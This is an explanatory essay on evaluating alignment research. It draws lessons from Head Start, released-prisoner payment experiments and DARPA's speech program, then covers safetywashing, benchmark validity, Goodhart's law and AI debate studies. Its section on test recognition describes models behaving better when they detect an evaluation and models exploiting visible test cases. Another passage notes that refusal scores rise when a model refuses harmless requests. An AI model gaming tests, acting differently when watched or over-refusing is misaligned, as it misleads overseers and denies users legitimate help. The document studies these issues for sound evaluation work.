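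After the first year, the children who had won a place were doing somewhat better. Ludwig and Phillips (2008) noted that the short-term effects mostly pointed toward a benefit, though many were not statistically significant. Most of the difference had gone by the end of first grade, and little of it was visible in third grade. The Heritage Foundation's *Head Start Earns an F* emphasized that among the four-year-olds, access to the program had improved only two of the outcomes measured by first grade. The National Head Start Association, the program's trade association, took a different view of the wider research in *The Head Start Advantage* (2017), which collected studies that found benefits, especially for Black and Hispanic children and for those who started with low skills.

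The lottery study's results were only partly what Campbell and Erlebacher might have hoped for. It found no sign that Head Start harmed children's learning, so a fair comparison did remove the most alarming finding, but it did not find lasting gains in test scores. It also can't show what the Westinghouse study should have found, because the two studies were more than thirty years apart and the alternatives to Head Start had changed.

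### When the control group gets help too

A lottery makes two groups alike at the start, but the people who lose it may still find what they wanted elsewhere. Greenberg and Barnow (2013), in *Flawed Social Experiments*, list this among ten faults they found in randomized evaluations. In a trial of alternative high schools for young people at risk of dropping out, 13% of the control group at one site, and 39% at another, attended the schools that were supposed to be closed to them. In a Danish experiment, almost a quarter of the controls received the job training being tested.

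If evaluators know how many people crossed over, they can correct for it:

effect of attending = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in attendance

Suppose that everyone in the treatment group attends one of these schools and 39% of the controls do as well. The lottery then changed attendance by only 61 percentage points, so the raw comparison shows 61% of the true effect. Dividing by 0.61 recovers the full effect, provided that the school helps pupils who would attend anyway as much as those who attend only if they win, and that winning the lottery does nothing by itself. The correction also enlarges the standard error in the same proportion, so it does not recover the lost precision. To restore the original minimum detectable effect, the evaluation would need about 2.7 times as many pupils.

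The Head Start evaluation had a harder version of this problem. Some children who lost the lottery got into Head Start anyway, and the formula can correct for this. Others went to different preschools, many of them also publicly funded. Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters estimated in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (2016) that about a third of the children who took up a place would otherwise have attended another preschool. For those children, the evaluation compared Head Start with another preschool.

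Kline and Walters found that Head Start raised early test scores by about 0.37 standard deviations for children who would otherwise have stayed at home, but made little or no difference for those who would otherwise have gone to another preschool. The average effect over both groups was therefore much smaller than the effect of going to preschool instead of staying at home.

The average comes directly from the lottery, but the split does not, because no lottery decided which children would stay at home. Kline and Walters had to infer the split from how winning a place changed the choices of different kinds of family, so it depends on their model of those choices. The model is reasonable, and it is hardly surprising that children gain little from attending one good preschool instead of another, but the 0.37 deserves less confidence than the average.

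Substitution also changes the cost of the program. When a child moves to Head Start from another publicly funded preschool, the government saves money on the place the child gives up. Once Kline and Walters counted these savings, they estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs under a wide range of assumptions.

Substitution is a weaker explanation for why the gains faded. It may have contributed among the younger children, because a three-year-old who lost the lottery could apply again the next year. But the four-year-olds who lost went on to kindergarten, and they too caught up with the Head Start children.

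A funder therefore needs to decide which comparison it cares about. A city that already has good preschools should ask what Head Start would add to them, and one that has none should ask how Head Start compares with staying at home. The same choice comes up when a team adds a new safety technique to a commercial language model. Such models have usually had a lot of safety training already, so a small improvement shows that the technique adds little to current practice, but it might still do much more for a model without that training. A team can also make the opposite mistake and choose a baseline that is too weak. Interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, has often drawn this criticism.

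### Payments to released prisoners

In the Baltimore experiment described earlier, where small payments cut re-arrests by 8 percent, researchers ran the scheme and chose the recipients by lottery. The Department of Labor then arranged larger experiments in Texas and Georgia to test whether an ordinary government agency could achieve the same result. In both states the payments had no net effect on re-arrests.

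Rossi blamed the way the state employment agencies ran the scheme. They treated the payments like unemployment benefits, so people could collect them only while out of work. The recipients stayed unemployed longer than the controls, and Rossi thought this led to more arrests. On this account, the payments reduced re-arrests by making recipients less in need of money, but the longer unemployment increased re-arrests by roughly the same amount.

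The total effect is the sum of these two routes:

net effect = direct effect of the money + (extra weeks unemployed × extra arrests per week unemployed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the money alone prevents 8 re-arrests per 100 people. The condition attached to it keeps them out of work for 8 more weeks on average, and each extra week leads to one more re-arrest per 100 people. The net effect is −8 + (8 × 1) = 0, so comparing the two groups shows no difference.

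In 1987, Rossi used the experiments as an example of a delivery system that counteracts the treatment. In *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation*, the first chapter of his 1990 book, Chen cited them as a case in which a crude estimate concealed a true effect. Both accepted the same account of what had happened, but Rossi faulted the program and Chen faulted the evaluation.

Whether Chen's or Rossi's reading is right depends on the verdict drawn from the experiments. It was correct to conclude that the scheme Texas and Georgia ran did not reduce re-arrests. If the account of the two routes is true, it would be wrong to conclude that giving released prisoners money does not keep them from being re-arrested, because the experiments tested a payment with a condition attached. Applying the result to payments in general would be an evaluation failure, and Chen's reading fits that mistake. Rossi's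 reading is more useful for a Texas legislator deciding whether to keep the scheme, because it identifies the part that needs to change.

### Zeisel's objection

All this assumes that the two effects were real. Hans Zeisel, a sociologist known for his work on statistics and the law, disputed that in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1982. He was criticizing *Money, Work, and Crime*, the 1980 book in which Rossi, Richard Berk and Kenneth Lenihan reported the experiments. Zeisel objected that they had run a controlled experiment, obtained a negative result, and then used a statistical model to argue that the payments had worked. He argued that the lottery supported the finding of no difference and that the beneficial effect existed only in the model.

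Rossi, Berk and Lenihan replied in the same issue, in "Saying It Wrong with Figures". They argued that the net result answered a narrower question than theirs. Economic theory gave them a reason to expect that payments tied to unemployment would discourage work, and the recipients did work less. They saw no reason to stop at the net result when they could investigate the separate effects that made it up.

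Both sides were partly right, but the arithmetic supports Zeisel more than the reply suggests. Because a lottery decided who got the payments, the experiment is good evidence that the payments prolonged unemployment, but who found work was not random. People with a drinking problem or no family to return to may be both harder to employ and more likely to be arrested, and someone in jail can't hold a job. For both reasons, unemployment and arrests would go together even if unemployment caused no arrests.

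This matters because the net effect is fixed at about zero. In the invented example, the payments add 8 weeks of unemployment. If each week causes one more arrest per 100 people, the money must have prevented 8 arrests per 100 people. If other causes explain half of that association, the money prevented only 4, and if they explain all of it, the money prevented none. The estimated benefit therefore depends entirely on the estimated harm from unemployment, the one link that the lottery did not test. A statistical model can try to adjust for the other causes, but this requires further assumptions.

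The best evidence on the other side comes from the Baltimore experiment, where researchers ran the payments themselves and found a benefit using only the lottery comparison. But the experiments took place in different states with different staff, so many things besides the condition on unemployment could explain why the results differed.

It also matters whether the later experiments, which found zero effect, were large enough to detect the benefit seen in Baltimore. Rossi's phrase "by 8 percent" could mean 8 percent of the usual rate or 8 percentage points. If half of all released prisoners are normally re-arrested, the first would be a fall from 50% to 46% and the second a fall to 42%. An evaluation with two equal groups needs about 610 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger fall, and about 2,450 in each for the smaller one. If an experiment was too small to detect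 the Baltimore benefit, its failure to find one doesn't need an explanation, and it is premature to suggest that two effects canceled each other out.

### How to tell whether two effects canceled out

The most direct test would be another lottery with three groups: one paid only while unemployed, one paid the same amount whether or not they worked, and one paid nothing. The same agency would have to run all three. If Rossi was right, the second group should find work sooner than the first and have fewer re-arrests than either of the others. If the payments do nothing, all three groups should have about the same number of re-arrests, however long they stay unemployed.

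Existing records could also help. If the payments work by reducing people's need for money, they should reduce thefts more than assaults. The benefit should also show up while the payments are still arriving, and the harm should build up later as the recipients fall behind in finding work. People who could not have worked anyway, for example because of a disability, should show the benefit without the harm. This evidence would be less convincing than the three-way lottery. It would count for much more if the researchers had written down these predictions before looking at the data, because with enough subgroups and kinds of crime to choose from, someone can nearly always find a benefit and a harm that cancel out.

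Alignment researchers may meet the same problem, but they can resolve it much more easily. Suppose a new training method halves the share of a model's statements that are false, from 10% to 5%, but also doubles the length of its answers. If answers go from ten statements to twenty, the average answer still has one false statement, so a test that counts false statements per answer will show no effect. The researchers can hold answer length constant and rerun the test the same afternoon, whereas nobody could assign released prisoners to a fixed number of weeks in work. If a team blames a disappointing score on longer answers without running this test, it has left out the evidence that was easiest to get.

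## Checking what alignment benchmarks measure

A benchmark can have enough questions and a fair baseline and still measure something other than the property in its name. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is supposed to measure. It was low in the invented agenda, where the test ignored the warnings and so hid real progress. Low construct validity can also make a score rise when the property has stayed the same or got worse.

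Suppose the foundation had asked instead whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often test this with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

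An old model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A new model is right 95% of the time and always reports complete certainty, so it is overconfident. Its score is 0.95 × 0² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.05, which is far better. This happens because the Brier score adds two quantities:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

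Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0 for the old model and 0.05² = 0.0025 for the new one. Refinement is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), averaged over the levels of confidence. It is 0.24 for the old model and 0.0475 for the new one. The whole improvement comes from the new model answering more questions correctly. A team could therefore report progress against overconfidence even though overconfidence had increased.

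Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this decomposition in *Safetywashing* to explain their results for chat models. Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but a measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

### Correlating safety scores with capability

The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted to know how many safety benchmarks had this problem. Their method has four steps.

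1. They collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The scores came from 12 capability benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
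3. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

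The measure of agreement in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%.

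They tested two benchmarks commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades other models' answers to 80 multi-turn questions. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability on MT-Bench and 62.1% on Chatbot Arena. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely, but some safety scores fell as models became more capable.

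| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge prefers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
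| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The paper compares these figures with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 67.5%, and treats anything below 40% as low. The comparison with 67.5% is a little unfair to the safety benchmarks. A score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them, so benchmarks correlate better with it than with a single test. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about √0.708, or 84%, with it. By that standard, MT-Bench is close to being a capability test, and Chatbot Arena is less close.

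The estimates are also imprecise, because 26 models is a small sample. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and from 30% to 82% for Chatbot Arena. For Discrim-Eval it runs from about −8% to 64%, which is too wide to conclude that its correlation is low. The true uncertainty is larger, because models from the same developer resemble each other.

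### What a high or low correlation shows

An obvious objection is that a property can improve with capability and still be a real safety property. Newer cars are both faster and safer in a crash, but crash tests still measure safety. Users are better off if a more capable model tells them fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason.

Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They write that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates highly with capability, more capable models will probably improve on that property anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will not solve. That is a sensible argument about what to fund, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that a high correlation means a benchmark likely measures capability instead of a distinct safety property. A correlation across models cannot show whether a test measures the wrong thing or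 measures something that improves along with capability. Someone has to examine the questions and the scoring to find out, as with the Brier score.

A funder wants to know whether the agenda caused the improvement. If the team compared an old model with a newer, larger one, the correlation between capabilities and benchmark scores matters a great deal. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capabilities score goes with 4 more points on a truthfulness test, and a laboratory releases a model that is 3 points more capable than its last one and scores 15 points higher on the test. The trend accounts for 12 of those points, which leaves 3 that might be due to the laboratory's alignment work. Even those 3 are doubtful, because individual models vary around the trend.

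If the team instead trained the same model with and without its method, most of this difficulty would disappear. *Safetywashing* concedes that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But it argues against relying on researchers to keep to such comparisons, because in earlier work on robustness people drifted away from metrics that controlled for capability. A funder, unlike the research community at large, can require the comparison as a condition of the grant. It should also ask for both models' scores on a few capability tests, in case the method simply made the model better at everything.

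Low correlations are also easy to misread. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin flip would have a correlation near zero.

### Whether a benchmark measures one property

The 2024 figures come from models that are now old, but later work has examined more benchmarks and newer models. Some of the problems lie in how benchmarks define what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often had contested definitions of targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence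 that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These judgments were somewhat subjective. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and set aside eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. They grouped the rest by the property each was meant to measure. If the benchmarks do measure those properties, two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a reasoning benchmark. Donald Campbell, the critic of the Westinghouse study, and Donald Fiske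 introduced this method in 1959 to check psychological tests.

The capability benchmarks agreed with each other regardless of label, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal and bias, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other, which partly supports the 2024 findings. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

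Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

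The scoring method also affected how benchmarks ranked models. Two benchmarks that both used a language model as judge tended to give similar rankings, even if they were meant to measure different things. A research agenda could therefore seem to have improved several safety properties when its models had only become better at producing answers that this kind of judge scores highly.

Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a team can raise a refusal score by making its model refuse nearly everything. A funder can guard against this by asking for a benchmark of harmless requests as well.

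Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof that safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may refer to several largely unrelated properties. In that case each benchmark could be valid, but a team that improved a model's score on one could not claim to have reduced bias in general.

The same question arises within a single benchmark. In an October 2026 audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for one tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks with a public leaderboard. On three of the four relevant datasets, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to study. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% across 81 models and 398 items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

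The audit used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its basic form gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates abler models from less able ones:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

If there is only one ability, adding others should not help to predict the results. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, while a version with separate abilities for direct requests, scenarios and copyright had a log-loss of 0.258 (lower is better). This means the geometric mean of the probability given to the true result rose from about 72% to 77%.

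The copyright items stand out most clearly from the rest. Passing them probably depends largely on how much text a model memorized, and less on whether it declines dangerous requests. The case for separating direct requests from scenarios is weaker. The correlation between the abilities measured by these two types of items was 0.785, and once the researchers removed the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one improved log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

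Mixing the three kinds of item can mislead someone comparing developers. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, 13 items showed a difference between the companies. When they matched models separately on each kind of item, only one item showed a difference. They warn that this matching may have hidden real differences, and they had only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other. All the results depend on two language models that served as judges.

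A rise in the HarmBench total is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for its parts. A developer that raised its model's pass rate on copyright by 20 points would raise the total by 5 points, even if the model refused no additional dangerous requests.

### When the benchmark leaves out the improvement

The HarmBench total can also hide progress. Suppose researchers pursuing an agenda train a model to recognize harmful requests inside longer scenarios, and its pass rate on those 99 items rises by 20 points. The total again rises by only 5 points. If the model passed 67% of every kind of item beforehand, and the researchers don't pair the results item by item, they have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the gain in the total. They have roughly a 90% chance if they evaluate only the 99 scenario items, even though those are a quarter of the data.

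Benchmarks that nearly every model passes leave even less room for improvement. If a model already refuses 94% of the prompts, a research agenda can raise its score by at most 6 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. In that analysis, 29 of the benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separated the leading models.

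Other benchmarks omit the relevant property entirely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks the designers had defined in advance, while just 34% stated which risks they left out. An agenda that finds or prevents a new kind of failure would get no credit on most of these benchmarks.

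The same review found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which weight all failures equally. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users would meet a failure by multiplying the share of harmful prompts a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. About 5 in 10,000 real queries concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. This gives about 11 self-harm failures and 69 hate or toxicity failures per million queries.

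Suppose one agenda raises refusals by 2.2 points in the first category, and another does the same in the second. A benchmark that weights the categories equally would score them equally, but the first agenda would prevent 11 failures per million queries and the second about 31. This calculation assumes that real prompts are as easy to refuse as those on the test. It also ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may well matter more than several offensive jokes. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity.

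The invented agenda would have done badly on many of the best-known alignment benchmarks. In a May 2026 position paper, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Two outside coders read the documentation and rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties of a conversation with a user. Their agreement was high (0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

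None of the 16 benchmarks gave credit for verification support, which means helping users check an answer, for example by pointing out what is uncertain. The invented team's warnings do this. In the main group of 11, only one benchmark gave even partial credit for letting users steer how a model reaches its answer. Other researchers do test a related ability, calibration, for example with the Brier score. But a team that works on helping users should not expect the standard benchmarks to measure that help.

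Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that no test of a model alone can distinguish between products built on it. For example, two medical assistants could use the same model, but one answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other has to ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, they gave three models an instruction to support verification. The instruction brought one model to the top of the scale and made no measurable difference to another. An agenda that improves such instructions could look like a success or a failure depending on which model the evaluator picked.

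### When the score becomes a target

A benchmark that measured the right property when researchers designed it may stop measuring it once grants and reputations depend on the results. Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law.

One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some forces improved it by not recording complaints they could not solve. In other cases, a caught burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, a school program paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers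 to questions on the final test.

Goodhart's law comes from economic policy and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Ulurmak and Kurban apply it to benchmarks and cite David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways a measure can fail like this.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, each on its own set of 200 questions with about half the answers right, the best will beat the average by about 6.5 points by chance.
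- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones. Slightly more cautious models may be safer, but a model that refuses everything is useless.
- Causal: the score and the property usually go together, but raising the score does not raise the property. Training a model to use hedging words, for example, need not make it better at recognizing its own mistakes.
- Adversarial: someone exploits the measure deliberately, as the Texarkana contractors did.

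The remedy for an inflated score depends on its cause. Retesting the winning version on new questions removes the effect of luck, but it won't help if the questions measure the wrong thing. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the cause can't be determined from the inflated score alone.

A benchmark can become less informative even if nobody cheats. Researchers keep the techniques that raise the score, so over time they collect techniques that suit that benchmark. Its questions may also end up in training data. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When other researchers gave models new problems of the same kind, the models did markedly worse. An alignment team can check for this by keeping some of its questions private. If the score rises on the public questions but stays flat on the private ones, the progress is probably illusory.

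### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, since a scenario can look artificial or resemble training examples. Training that rewards good behavior on test-like prompts could be enough to cause this, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Ulurmak and Kurban note that researchers have studied whether models behave differently in monitored and unmonitored conditions, and that the results apply to the particular prompts and training in each experiment. They also mention a report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, on models that exploited visible test cases instead of doing the task. They treat these cases as examples, not as estimates of how common the behavior is.

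Test recognition matters because training can change how often it occurs. The rate of bad behavior in a test is:

measured rate = (1 − r) × u + r × a

Here r is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, u is its rate of bad behavior when it does not, and a is the rate when it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 20%, u is 12.5% and a is zero. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%. After a team trains the model, the measured rate falls to 4%. The training may have made the model better behaved. But the rate would also be 4% if the training had only raised r to 68%, because 0.32 × 12.5% = 4%. The model would then still misbehave 12.5% of the time in real use.

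Recognition can hide progress too. If the untrained model already recognizes 90% of the runs, its measured rate of bad behavior is only 1.25%. A method that eliminated the behavior would lower the rate by 1.25 points, which most evaluations are too small to detect.

The simplest check is to set aside runs in which the model's writing shows signs that it recognized the test, then compare the remaining runs before and after training. This check is imperfect because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios it recognizes may differ in difficulty from the others. A more convincing check is to prepare two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and assign them at random. If the trained model behaves well only when the signs are obvious, the team should not claim that its method works in ordinary use. If it behaves equally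 well in both versions, the result is encouraging, provided the second version passed for ordinary use.

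## Checking the milestones and the timing

A milestone can mislead a funder even if the measurement behind it is accurate. Suppose the invented foundation had asked for 10,000 checked answers by month nine. The team could meet that target by checking easy questions about capital cities, which the model rarely gets wrong, and learn almost nothing about the model's mistakes. The team could also miss the target because it spent the spring building a faster way to check answers, which other groups then adopted. Or the foundation could test the warnings in month nine even though the method needs 50,000 checked answers to work at all.

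A speech recognition program from the 1970s shows that a team can meet its targets without getting much closer to its goal, and that progress can occur where nobody set a target. Research on AI debate shows the effects of testing a method early.

### A speech program that met its targets

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office at the US defense research agency DARPA, started a program called Speech Understanding Research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he went against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a computer that could follow 10,000 words spoken by anyone, while his advisers called for 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers and a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. An EBSCO encyclopedia entry describes a two-year opening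 phase with many teams, after which DARPA would keep the four most promising.

The advisers' targets were unusually specific for the time:

- The system should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers.
- It should have a 1,000-word vocabulary and a grammar restricted to one task.
- It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences.
- It should need no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.
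- It should be working within five years.

Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the milestones in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of test sentences from five speakers, using roughly a tenth of the computing allowed.

Harpy did this by storing, in one large network, every sentence its grammar permitted and the ways each word might sound. It then searched the network for the path that best matched the recording. The grammar covered requests for documents. On average, only about 33 words could come next at each point in a sentence, so Harpy seldom had to choose among all 1,011. With 33 choices at each step, there are about 1.3 billion possible six-word sentences, compared with about a billion billion if all 1,011 words were allowed. Harpy could not correctly recognize a sentence outside its grammar, however clearly the speaker said it.

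The targets limited the vocabulary and the error rate but let each team choose how difficult its grammar would be. HWIM, a system from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, understood only about 44% of its test sentences, but its grammar allowed about 196 words at each point in a sentence. A system with a simpler grammar could score higher without being better at recognizing speech.

DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of testing at the start, and they later argued about how the tests were run. The National Research Council thinks Harpy may have exceeded the benchmarks, but some researchers and DARPA managers believed that the program had failed. DARPA ended it before the second five years. J.C.R. Licklider, one of the advisers who had proposed the targets, later said that "the speech project met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". He thought the program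 had lacked an impressive device to demonstrate, and that it was too early to push for a working system. Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field.

The skeptics at DARPA were right that a 95% score on a tiny language was weak evidence that anyone was close to the system Roberts wanted. Critics also complained that Harpy had almost no linguistic ability. The work was still useful, because Harpy's search method, which kept only the most promising paths at each step, became standard in later speech recognizers. But the score was not evidence for or against the method's value.

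### Progress that no milestone covered

Much of the program's lasting value came from work not specified in its targets. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, ignored most of what their colleagues were trying to teach computers about English and relied on statistics, such as how likely one word is to follow another. Their program, Dragon, was a predecessor of Harpy and soon outperformed competing systems. The Bakers left for IBM in 1975 and later founded a company that released dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997. Another Carnegie Mellon system, Hearsay-II, introduced a way to combine separate sources of knowledge through a shared database, and researchers used this method well beyond speech.

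The robot Shakey is a similar case. The Stanford Research Institute built it with DARPA's support and had to do basic research on planning and machine vision to do so. The results of this research lasted, but DARPA's expectations changed and the institute drew heavy criticism.

These stories are easier to tell in hindsight, because almost any large program will have produced something that looks important 20 years later. The National Research Council was also writing a history of how public money had helped computing. Better dictation software might have arrived at about the same time without DARPA, since IBM and Bell Laboratories were also working on speech and some of the statistical methods came from outside AI.

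A funder can't wait 20 years to find out, but it can look for unplanned results before it closes a program. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research persuaded DARPA to pay for a study of the speech program, with visits to all the sites to record what had succeeded and failed. The study would have been more useful before DARPA decided against the program's second five years.

DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance. Annual evaluations on shared test material helped good techniques spread quickly, but they may have narrowed the range of approaches. The same worry comes up in the dispute over shared metrics for alignment.

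### Early experiments on debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, chooses between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

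In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with people in every role. Fourteen freelance writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and wrote short arguments, supported by quotations, for right and wrong answers to questions about the stories. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the whole story in front of them. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

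The quotations helped, but the arguments did not. Low statistical power is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help, because a gain of 5 points would probably have shown up with more than 1,400 questions and three workers on each. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had responded to the other.

The team therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time it chose the better-performing half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of argument. The difference was not significant, and the team concluded that for reading comprehension "debate is not a helpful format".

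*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of questions but hid the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters quoted. The judge could keep asking questions, with a small penalty for each round. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely significant, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 21 percentage points.

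They also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the confidence interval runs from debate being about 15 points worse to 11 points better, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage for debate as large as the one with human debaters.

GPT-4 was also bad at debating. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse at deceiving judges. When it had to argue alone for a wrong answer, it fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers in the same position.

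Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported much better results with AI debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and had it write 16 versions of each argument so that another model could pick the most persuasive. The judges still could not see the stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

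Anyone who gave up on AI debaters because of the 78% would have done so just before the debaters began to work. Khan and colleagues changed more than the model, including the prompts and the debate length, so the improvement can't all be attributed to a better debater. But the debaters' repetitive quoting was already a sign that the 2023 test had come too early.

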